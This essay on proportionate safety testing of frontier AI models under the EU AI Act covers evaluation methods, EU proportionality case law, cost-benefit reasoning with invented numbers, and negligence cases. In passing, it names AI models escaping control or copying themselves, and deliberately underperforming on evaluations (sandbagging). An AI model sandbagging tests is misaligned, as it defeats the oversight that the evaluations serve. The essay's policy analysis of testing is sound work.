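# What proportionate safety testing means when the worst harms are rare and extreme

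## Why proportion is hard to judge when the worst harm is rare

Proportionate safety testing means matching the effort spent testing an AI model to the risk the model poses. The idea has legal force in the European Union, where the AI Act, the main law on artificial intelligence, ties the assessment of the most advanced models to how severe and how probable the harm is. Courts in many countries apply a similar standard when they ask, after an accident, whether a careful company would have done more to prevent it.

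Proportion is manageable to judge for most products because failures happen often enough to count. A manufacturer of electric kettles can look up how many caught fire last year and work out what another week of testing is worth. There is no such record for the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI. Any single model is very unlikely to cause them, but the damage could be as large as a national economy. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss, and because nobody can measure the probability or put an upper limit on the loss, the result can justify almost any amount of testing or almost none.

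### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available. General-purpose means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and that other companies can build products on it. The frontier keeps moving, so the AI Act uses a rough proxy and presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code through which developers can show that they meet their duties. The experts who chaired its drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall in the top group, but in the statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

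Passing the line brings a model under the law but reveals little about its dangers. Learning about those requires a model evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists eight example methods, which differ enormously in price.

Automated question sets are among the cheapest tests. Software gives the model hundreds or thousands of questions on subjects such as virology or network security and marks the answers. The test is quick and easy to repeat, but it measures the model's knowledge rather than what a person could do with its help.

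Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to produce dangerous material it should refuse, comes closer to real misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring what models add to people's ability to cause harm, identifies two weaknesses in how developers do this now. The exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful text, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it. The reports also rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

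Uplift studies are meant to fill that gap. Usually, one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it with ordinary tools. The uplift is the difference between their results. The task is normally a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. These studies are among the more expensive tests because they need volunteers, supervision and weeks of work.

It also matters who does the testing. Under the Code, developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or they have made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out both exceptions.

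Whatever the method, the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples from the Code, such as more computing time for each answer, access to tools, and further training. The effort has to match what a real attacker could do. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Testing before release also misses some problems entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discussing AI agents, mentions reliance on outdated information, which may come to light only in real-world use.

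The burden of a test is the money, computing and staff it requires, plus any delay, intrusion or danger it causes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) separates the cost of designing a test from the cost of running it. Its examples of intrusion include access to sensitive parts of the model and interruption of its service. Testing can create danger because evaluators often want a copy of the model without its safeguards, which a thief would also want.

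### Why the severe risks are tail risks

A tail risk is a risk whose expected harm lies mostly in outcomes that are very unlikely and very severe. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Earthquakes are an example, because a few rare ones cause most of the total damage.

Several of the dangers that EU law names are rare and extreme. Recital 110 of the AI Act, in the explanatory preamble, mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that escape human control or copy themselves, and single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. It also mentions bias and disinformation, which can cause small harms every day and need not be tail risks. CSET (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers who follow the Code must always assess: chemical,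 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The first three fit the description of rare and extreme harms well, but manipulation fits it less clearly.

For a model to contribute to a mass-casualty biological attack, somebody must want to carry one out, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials, and succeed at laboratory work where the model's advice made the difference. Each requirement makes such an attack less likely but doesn't reduce the number of deaths if one happens.

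Testing cannot directly measure the probability of a very rare harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) includes the use of AI to create a bioweapon among events too rare, or too far in the future, to have a measurable frequency. A statistician who counts only past events may set the probability at zero. One who starts from a prior estimate and updates it will set it above zero, and a cautious one may use the top of the plausible range. The choice of method also affects behaviour, because a company that is allowed to report zero for any harm it has not observed has a reason to monitor less. Estimates vary with the unit as well. The chance that one conversation with a model causes harm is tiny, but the chance that at least one conversation does so in a year, across all users, is much larger.

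Even if people agree on the probability of a harm, they may disagree about the risk, because the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity without saying how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues point out that multiplying the two can rate an extreme harm as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. They are writing about how the Act sorts AI systems into risk classes rather than how much to test a frontier model, but the definition of risk is the same.

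Tail risks also get too little attention for less technical reasons. In a 2024 article on what he calls algorithmic black swans, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that people, lawmakers included, systematically overlook rare and extreme events, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss what they cannot easily quantify. He adds that companies that build AI do not bear the cost of harm that spreads across society, so they undervalue safeguards in their own calculations.

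### What the AI Act requires

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to providers (the companies that put models on the market) whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines that store it from attack.

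Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Paragraph 2(d) of *Article 56*, on codes of practice, requires the measures for assessing and managing systemic risks to be "proportionate to the risks" and to take account of their severity and probability. This requirement applies directly to the officials who oversee the codes, and to developers through the codes themselves. Developers are also protected by the general principle of proportionality in EU law, which requires anything a regulator demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of EU amendments in force since July 2026, changed only paragraph 6 of Article 56, which concerns the review of codes.

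The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it has no settled method for judging proportion. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office and wrote in a personal capacity, say that weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes is an "open challenge".

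### Three questions that "proportionate" blurs

People who disagree about whether a test is proportionate are often answering different questions.

For a regulator, proportionality limits what it may use public power to demand from a company. The regulator acts before anything has gone wrong, needs a legal basis for making the company spend money, and must be able to defend the demand if the company challenges it.

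A court may later find that a developer who did everything the regulator asked was still careless about a danger the regulator never considered. The case usually comes to court because someone has suffered harm and wants compensation. By then everyone knows which danger caused the harm, and the judge has to reconstruct how things looked to the developer at the time.

A further question is what a developer should do even if no regulator has asked and no court will ever hear the case. This question matters especially for catastrophes, because a large enough loss would exceed everything the company owns, and the threat of damages stops deterring it beyond that point. The developer also has considerable discretion. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers decide for themselves when to stop testing, and that nothing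 compels them to disclose this as a decision.

Three readings of proportion offer to supply the missing measure:

- On the cost-benefit reading, a developer has tested enough once the next test would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent.
- On the precautionary reading, authorities may demand testing against a serious risk before science has fully established it.
- On the capability-threshold reading, the model's measured abilities decide: at a defined level the developer must test more, add safeguards or stop.

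Cost-benefit analysis comes from negligence law and the work of courts, precaution from EU cases about what public authorities may do, and thresholds from rules that developers first wrote for themselves. Because these approaches began as answers to different questions, a rule that works well for one purpose needs a new argument before anyone applies it to another.

### An invented model

An example with fixed numbers shows where the readings part. The numbers are invented, and nobody has figures this tidy for a real model.

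Suppose a developer has finished training a frontier model. Released without further testing, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, counted over its whole time in use and across all its users. That is the central estimate. Experts range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The loss would be €100 billion, or €10 trillion in the worst version. Multiplying each probability by each loss gives the expected loss:

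| Chance of catastrophe | If the loss is €100 billion | If the loss is €10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €100,000 | €10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | €10 million | €1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | €1 billion | €100 billion |

The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of a million, and none of the experts has made a mistake in arithmetic.

The developer can buy three packages of tests. Package A might consist of automated question sets and a short round of red-teaming. Package B adds longer expert red-teaming with better elicitation, and package C adds an uplift study and outside evaluation, which delay the release. A package catches a dangerous case if its results would reveal the danger in a model whose release would otherwise end in catastrophe. Catching the danger avoids only 80% of the loss, because a fix may fail or come too late. Package A catches 20% of dangerous cases,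 so it removes 20% × 80% = 16% of the expected loss.

| Package | Added cost | Total cost so far | Dangerous cases caught | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.2 million | €0.2 million | 20% | 16% |
| B | €3 million | €3.2 million | 50% | 40% |
| C | €15 million, delay included | €18.2 million | 70% | 56% |

The total expected loss ranges from half the price of package A, using the most optimistic estimate and the smaller loss, to more than 5,000 times the price of all three packages together, using the most pessimistic estimate and the larger loss. Testing would still be far from complete, because package C misses 30% of dangerous cases.

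On package A, the model scores just below its developer's capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's own rules require more tests, more safeguards or a halt. The model may fall short of that dangerous level, or it may have reached it while the testers failed to draw out its full ability.

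## The EU proportionality test applied to a model evaluation

The EU's principle of proportionality is much older than its law on AI. It appears in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the EU may not go further than its treaties' objectives require. The article gives no method for deciding what they require, so judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union had to develop one, often in disputes about farming.

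In March 1988 the Council, where the member states' governments vote on EU law, banned the use of certain hormones in livestock. Fedesa, a European animal-health federation, and several drug companies challenged the ban in the English High Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa*, the Court set out the conditions for such a ban. It must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. If several measures would be appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous. The ban's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

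The companies attacked the ban on all of these points. They argued that nobody could enforce it, that it would create a dangerous black market, that information and advice would reassure consumers just as well, and that traders would lose far more than the public gained. The Court of Justice replied that inspectors had other ways of checking besides testing the meat, that a partial ban might not prevent a black market either, and that advice and labels would not remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules. It dealt with the traders' losses in one sentence, saying that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders. It estimated neither the losses nor the benefit to health. Although this is a leading case on proportionality, it contains almost no weighing, because the Council had wide discretion in farm policy and the judges were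 only looking for a manifest mistake.

A requirement to run safety tests costs a company money but doesn't close its business. It is therefore closer to Schräder, a 1989 case in which the Court applied the same conditions to "measures imposing financial charges on economic operators" (quoted in *Principle of Proportionality*). By 2001, in the Jippes judgment, the Court was stating the test for measures of the EU institutions in general, according to *The exercise of powers* from CVCE, an archive on European integration.

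### Whom the test binds

These conditions all restrain public authorities. An AI developer is not an EU institution, so it cannot violate the principle by testing too little, although it may violate Article 55 of the AI Act. It is free to test far more than any official could demand. The principle matters to a developer when the AI Office, or the Commission as a whole, asks it for something.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check that the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information already gathered is insufficient, which is itself a small necessity test. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and for that purpose the article does not require it to request documents first. In both cases, a request for access to the model must state its purpose and reasons, which the provider can dispute if it thinks a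 smaller request would have been enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Such access can still be very intrusive and may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are all a thief needs to copy the model) and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also have the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do. In November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals on embedded evaluations, in which, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*, outside evaluators have employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

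*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that these powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses formal powers where those are not sufficient. Much of the argument about proportionality will therefore be about the tests a provider has chosen and whether officials could justify asking for more.

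### Suitability: does the test tell you enough?

Mougan and colleagues try to make the legal steps usable for evaluators. Their paper developed out of AI Office workshops. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, announced it in *New paper in Science* (2026), which identifies nine of the 22 authors as AI Office staff and two as the Centre's own.

In their version, a suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk in question. They call this informational value and judge it by four criteria:

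- A realistic test reflects conditions outside the laboratory. For a cyberattack, these include noisy inputs, incomplete information and the people involved.
- A sensitive test registers meaningful changes in performance. It cannot do this if every model passes, or if it is so hard that every model scores close to zero.
- A specific test measures something that matters to the risk, such as a skill that an attacker would need at one stage of an attack.
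- A rigorous test follows measurement science, so that it measures what it is supposed to measure and gives consistent results.

The evaluator also has to consider how people will use the model and how its output could lead to harm, since most model output causes no harm.

Package A in the invented example meets these criteria unevenly. Its automated question sets add rigour but not realism, and they lose sensitivity once frontier models answer nearly every question correctly. The short round of red-teaming makes the package more realistic, but it is unclear whether that is enough, because Mougan and colleagues set no minimum. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree and leave the required level to case-by-case judgment, with advice from scientists.

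### Necessity: is there a cheaper way to learn as much?

Under the second step, an evaluation is "necessary" if no less burdensome evaluation provides at least as much information. It need not be indispensable to anyone's safety.

The evaluations that pass form a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. The table compares the three packages from the invented example with two other made-up options.

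| Option | Total cost | Dangerous cases caught | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.2 million | 20% | Yes |
| A with a much larger question set | €5 million | 35% | No, because A and B catch more for less |
| A and B | €3.2 million | 50% | Yes |
| A and B with a second red team | €20 million | 60% | No, because A, B and C catch more for less |
| A, B and C | €18.2 million | 70% | Yes |

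A regulator could not justify requiring the larger question set, because expert red-teaming would reveal more at a lower price. The comparison rules out this kind of waste but leaves three options, the most expensive of which costs 91 times as much as the cheapest. Each is "necessary" for the amount of information it provides, and this step does not determine how much information to seek.

Real comparisons are harder because burden includes intrusion as well as money. A cheap test that requires the model's weights and an expensive one that uses only the public interface can both pass the necessity step, because neither is less burdensome in both respects. The more kinds of burden a regulator counts, the fewer options this step will eliminate.

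Effectiveness has several dimensions too. One test may reveal more about whether a model can plan an attack, another about whether it can carry one out, and both results have measurement error. Mougan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare tests on a set of measures. If the evidence is still ambiguous, somebody must judge whether the remaining differences matter for the risk being evaluated. If the differences are negligible, the tests count as equally effective and only the least burdensome is necessary.

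### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper tries the procedure on one danger, that somebody could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three published methods, all of which have the model work through hacking tasks step by step in a closed environment.

HonestCyberEval is the easiest and cheapest test. It shows the model segments of real code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. An attacker would not get this help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. The test is self-contained and costs little to set up or rerun.

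BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security professionals work and covers more stages of an attack. Its wider range of tasks makes it easier to tell a mediocre model from a good one and to see where each gets stuck. But evaluators have to set up several connected systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym has a larger and more varied collection of software flaws and tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation. It also has many instances of the same task, which makes its results more statistically reliable. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

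Mougan and colleagues find all three methods suitable by a fairly forgiving standard, under which it is "arguably enough" that a test is specific and realistic for one concrete scenario and that nothing suggests a lack of sensitivity or rigour. None of the three covers every kind of cyberattack; all leave out code-breaking, for example. They also place versions of all three methods on the Pareto frontier. Evaluators can run each method with more or fewer tasks, or with better or worse software around the model, so each yields a range of tests that differ in burden and effectiveness.

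The case study doesn't give prices or effectiveness scores for these options, so it illustrates the reasoning more than it shows that the reasoning works. A regulator who followed it would still have to choose among three kinds of test.

### Balancing, and the case for starting cheap

At the balancing step, the regulator weighs what an evaluation would reveal against its burden. If the burden clearly outweighs the benefit, the regulator should choose a less burdensome evaluation, even though it would reveal less. The word "clearly" favours testing, because the regulator can still require an evaluation whose burden is somewhat greater than its benefit.

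The model's risk profile and the provider's capacity guide the choice. The risk profile is the latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, together with how much confidence that estimate deserves. Before an estimate exists, the regulator can use early signs such as the training data, the development techniques or the expected number of users. The provider's capacity includes whether it caused its own constraints. For example, a developer that announced a launch date before planning its tests would have weak grounds to complain about delay.

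The paper recommends starting with tests that need few resources, such as simple prompts or multiple-choice questions. If a model "convincingly and unambiguously fails" these, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and that may be enough to rule out an elevated risk. If the result is inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of danger, evaluators move on to realistic tasks with longer running times and access to tools. They continue until they have enough confidence in the risk estimate. In the cyber example, the regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk.

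*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) makes a similar proposal for an earlier decision, which is which models should count as posing systemic risk. An external expert wrote the report for the Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position. It suggests two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take a low-cost set of general ability tests, plus efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a threshold and showed no warning signs in those checks would generally be exempt from further safety testing, unless it was designed for or used in a highly sensitive field. The others would go on to targeted tests for dangers such as weapons and hacking.

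Both proposals make sense for the many models that are plainly too weak to cause a disaster. The invented model is a harder case because it scored just below its developer's capability threshold. That is not a clear failure, so testing would continue under the approach of Mougan and colleagues.

### When failing an easy test is reassuring

Cheap tests save money only if evaluators can stop after a good result. Stopping is safe if a model that fails the easy test would also fail the hard one. How far this holds depends on how the two tests are related.

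HonestCyberEval tests models on an easier version of the real task. A model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the faulty code will probably struggle to find and exploit a hidden one. A multiple-choice test offers much weaker reassurance because it measures a different ability. A model that remembers little virology might still give useful help if it can search the web, run software and work on a problem for several hours.

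Models can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. A software bug may spoil the answers, the model may refuse to cooperate, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Commission's Code requires developers to guard against all three in the full assessment before release but exempts the lighter tests they run at other points, so those tests are the most likely to produce a misleading failure.

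Vanschoren also points out that a model with modest general ability may still be dangerous in one particular area, and that general tests often miss this. His own first tier only partly guards against this problem, because the extra checks cover manipulation and loss of control but not biological weapons or hacking. A middling general model with unusually good knowledge of pathogens could therefore avoid the tests designed to find that knowledge, unless it was built for or used in a sensitive field.

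Mougan and colleagues don't report how often a model fails an easy test and then passes a hard one, but even a low rate would matter. If 2% of the models that fail the easy test could do the dangerous task, a regulator who cleared 50 models because they failed the easy test would, on average, clear one that could do the dangerous task.

A clean result may also move the risk estimate very little. Package A catches only 20% of dangerous cases, so a pass lowers the central estimate of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.8 in 10,000. A screen would have to catch 90% of dangerous cases to lower it to 1 in 100,000. This is a reason for the regulator to find out how much a cheap test catches before deciding to stop testing after a pass, not a reason to skip cheap tests.

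### Comparing tests that have never met the harm

The necessity step is also hard to apply to tail risks. To judge whether two tests are equally effective, you need to know how often each one finds the danger, and there is no record of this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose one test catches 50% of dangerous models and another catches 70%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to try each test on roughly 90 models known to be dangerous. They have no such models for the worst harms. They can instead train a harmful ability or tendency into a model and see which tests find it. The Code lists such "model organisms" among its example methods. But planted dangers may be easier to find than unintended ones.

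Hacking is one of the easier areas in which to compare tests, because software flaws are plentiful and a computer can check whether an attack on a harmless copy of a program works. In 2025 Vanschoren described cybersecurity testing as quite mature but tests for manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. The case study's success in comparing three hacking tests is therefore weak evidence that regulators could do the same for the other dangers.

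It is also hard to say when a difference between tests is negligible. In the invented example, catching one more dangerous case in every hundred removes 0.8% of the expected loss, because catching a case prevents only 80% of the damage. At the central probability, that is worth €80,000 if the catastrophe costs €100 billion and €8 million if it costs €10 trillion. A gap of one percentage point might therefore be trivial or worth more than packages A and B together.

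For tail risks, a regulator cannot settle the second step, necessity, without deciding how seriously to take the larger loss, a judgment meant for the final balancing step. If officials treat two tests as equally effective merely because no evidence separates them, they will choose the cheaper one by default.

### Small companies and large harms

Mougan and colleagues measure burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. Package C adds €15 million to the cost of testing, which is 30% of annual revenue for a company with €50 million in revenue and 0.03% for one with €50 billion. The same requirement could close the smaller company and barely affect the larger one, which is a reason to treat them differently.

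However, if the two companies release equally capable models, a catastrophe caused by the smaller company's model would kill just as many people. Lighter testing for small providers would also give anyone looking for dangerous help a reason to try those providers' models first. Small firms would find little support in Fedesa, where the Court accepted that an important enough objective could justify substantial losses for some traders.

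A better way to help a small provider is to change who pays for the tests or how much paperwork goes with them. The Code mostly does this. It lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports to the AI Office and ask it for help arranging outside evaluations. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure and free, publicly available safety tests. These measures reduce the burden without making the tests less informative. In the terms of the necessity step, they move the frontier, so a small company can afford a more informative test.

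A provider's size may still matter when two tests are about equally good. If one is much easier for a small team to run, the regulator should accept that one. For a severe tail risk, it is much harder to justify letting a provider with limited means release a model on less information.

### The weighing that remains

Mougan and colleagues end by asking researchers to work out how much information makes an evaluation suitable, how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective, and how to make evaluations cheaper or less intrusive without learning less from them. They also ask people who design tests to publish each test's burden and effectiveness alongside those of the alternatives. This work would help officials draw the frontier more accurately, but choosing a point on it would still require what the paper calls "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

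The choice is difficult partly because the two sides have no common unit. In Fedesa the Court weighed the disadvantages of a ban against the aims of the law. Mougan and colleagues weigh burden against information, which protects people only if someone acts on it. A €50,000 check that stops a disastrous release may protect more people than a €15 million study that teaches evaluators a great deal but changes no decision. To weigh a test's information, a regulator needs some way to estimate how much protection it will provide.

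Cost-benefit analysis, precaution and capability thresholds are rival ways of making that conversion, though some writers combine them. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for instance, draws on both precaution and cost-benefit theory to propose how strict the Act's requirements for AI systems should be. But a combination still needs a rule for cases where its parts disagree, such as package C.

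On the cost-benefit reading, the developer compares package C's €15 million price with the expected harm it would remove. Experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 would buy the package, but those who put it at 1 in a million would not.

On the precautionary reading, such wide disagreement is a reason to keep testing. Mougan and colleagues lean this way, giving "considerable weight" to continuing to test until confidence in the estimate is adequate.

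On the capability-threshold reading, the value of the next test depends on whether it could show that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model scored just below the threshold on package A, the developer would run package B, which has better elicitation, and would run package C only if it was still unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold.

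## The cost-benefit reading in negligence law

Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The rule that testing should stop when the next test would cost more than the expected harm it prevents comes from this area of law. The best-known statement of this rule is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge.

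In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Workers from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of the row of barges she was in, and soon afterwards the row broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and later invented a story to explain his absence.

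Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about unattended boats and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the boat will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

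Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that wartime traffic kept the harbour busy and that hurried workers might be careless with the lines. Against this he weighed the attendant's freedom, saying that the barge must not become his "prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether the same was true at night.

The way he divided the damages is as useful for AI testing as the formula. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose or hitting the tanker, but he could have called for help before the *Anna C* sank. The owner therefore recovered all of the collision damages but only two thirds of the sinking damages. A precaution should count for the part of the loss it would have avoided. Multiplying P by the whole of L gives the right answer only for a precaution that would remove the entire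 risk.

American lawyers now usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that does not itself bind courts. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open casebook, reproduces section 3, which lists three "primary factors": the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce it. Because likelihood and severity must be foreseeable, a court should judge a developer on what the developer could have known before release. The factors are part of a wider judgment about reasonable care "under all the circumstances", so the Restatement does not reduce negligence to a calculation.

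### Why stop at the break-even point?

Money spent on one precaution is not available for another. If spending €15 million on an uplift study would reduce expected harm by €1.6 million, and spending it on protecting the model from theft would reduce expected harm by €20 million, a rule requiring the study leaves the public in more danger. Developers also have to stop testing at some point, because no set of tests catches everything. A developer that stops at the break-even point can explain why, and a critic can dispute a particular number in the calculation.

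The rule does not especially favor developers, because it can require a test that no competitor runs and no regulator has requested. When the potential loss is very large, even a test with a small chance of finding the danger may be worth spending millions on.

### What one more test is worth

A test prevents a catastrophe only if several things happen. The model must be one whose release would otherwise end in catastrophe, the new test must catch a danger that the earlier tests missed, and the developer must then avoid at least part of the loss. Multiplying these together gives the rule:

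**value of one more test = probability of catastrophe × added chance of catching it × avoidable loss**

In the invented example, catching the danger avoids 80% of a €100 billion loss, or €80 billion. Package B raises the share of dangerous cases caught from 20% to 50%, so at the central probability its value is 1/10,000 × 30% × €80 billion, which is €2.4 million.

| Package | Added chance of catching the danger | Value | Added cost | Worth buying? |
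|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percentage points | €1.6 million | €0.2 million | Yes |
| B | 30 percentage points | €2.4 million | €3 million | No |
| C | 20 percentage points | €1.6 million | €15 million | No |

The developer has to assess each package separately. Together, A and B cost €3.2 million and remove €4 million of expected loss, but the surplus on A hides the fact that B costs €0.6 million more than the expected loss it removes.

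A clean result on package A doesn't change the value of B, because two effects cancel out. A catastrophe becomes about a fifth less likely, but the share of dangerous cases that B would catch rises from 30 in 100 to 30 in 80.

The calculation assumes that the developer will act on a bad result. If there is only an even chance that managers would delay the release, every package loses half its value. False alarms also add to the expected cost. If package B wrongly flags 1% of safe models, and each false alarm causes €20 million of needless delay, its expected cost rises by €200,000. Testing 10,000 models like this one would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one true alarm, so managers might soon stop believing the test.

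### The estimates decide the result

The same rule leads to very different decisions when the estimates change. This table shows which packages are worth buying across the range of expert opinion in the example.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the loss is €100 billion | If the loss is €10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | A | A, B and C |
| 1 in 100 | A, B and C | A, B and C |

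A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that nobody needs the exact probability. For a €100 billion loss, package A is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 80,000, package B if it is above 1 in 8,000, and package C if it is above roughly 1 in 1,070. The developer only has to know whether the probability is above or below each figure. This helps when experts disagree within a narrow range, but in the example all three break-even points fall inside the experts' range.

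The result also depends on how the developer combines the experts' estimates. Expected harm depends on the average of the plausible probabilities, weighted by their credibility, and a single high estimate can raise that average a lot. Package C fails if the developer uses only the central estimate. If the developer instead gives the central estimate nine tenths of the weight and the 1-in-100 estimate one tenth, the average is about 1 in 900. Package C is then worth €17.4 million and passes.

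A company that wants to release its model and a regulator who wants more tests could therefore use the same formula, consult the same experts, and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether to give the most worried expert a tenth of the weight or none. Estimating the loss raises a similar problem, and if the loss has no upper limit, multiplying it by its probability may not produce a usable figure.

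### What testing costs

The burden is easier to estimate because developers pay it. Automated tests are cheap by the industry's standards. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000. Tests that involve people cost more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in a 2025 trial of AI coding tools. At that rate, an uplift study with 100 people working 40 hours each would cost $600,000 in pay, not counting supervision or laboratories.

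Delay can cost much more than either. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and safety work. If a model would bring in €1 billion a year, each week of delay postpones about €19 million of revenue, more than the price of package C.

However, the revenue a developer loses when testing delays a release is a poor measure of what society loses. If customers buy from a competitor instead, the competitor gains much of what the developer loses. If they keep using the developer's previous model, they lose only the improvement. A developer that counts all its lost sales will therefore overstate the burden of testing.

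The error can also lead to too much precaution, when the precaution hurts people outside the company. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. Under the usual legal definition, failing to slow down is unreasonable. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also deprives patients of $480 worth of care. The full cost of slowing down is then $530, which is more than the $500 benefit.

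Delaying a frontier model might hold back medical research or improvements in software security. Those losses belong in the calculation, but the developer should have to support them with evidence as strong as it demands for the catastrophe. Otherwise it could count a speculative benefit in full while dismissing a speculative harm.

### How English judges treated small risks

Judges hardly ever do sums like these. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, the legal scholar Richard Wright argues that courts rarely mention the formula and that it almost never explains their decisions. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions during five decades as a federal judge and applied it in none. Wright thinks courts rely on standards of justice that consider people's rights and their relationships with one another. If he is right, a developer cannot expect a judge to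 excuse it for skipping package B merely because the package cost €0.6 million more than it was worth.

Three decisions by senior British judges show how courts treat small risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, heard the claim of a Miss Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball while standing outside her house. The batsman was almost 100 yards away, and the ball had cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that balls had been hit out of the ground about six times in 38 years. The cricket club knew this could happen again, but the Lords found that the club had not been negligent. In Lord Porter's words, there must be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate" an injury.

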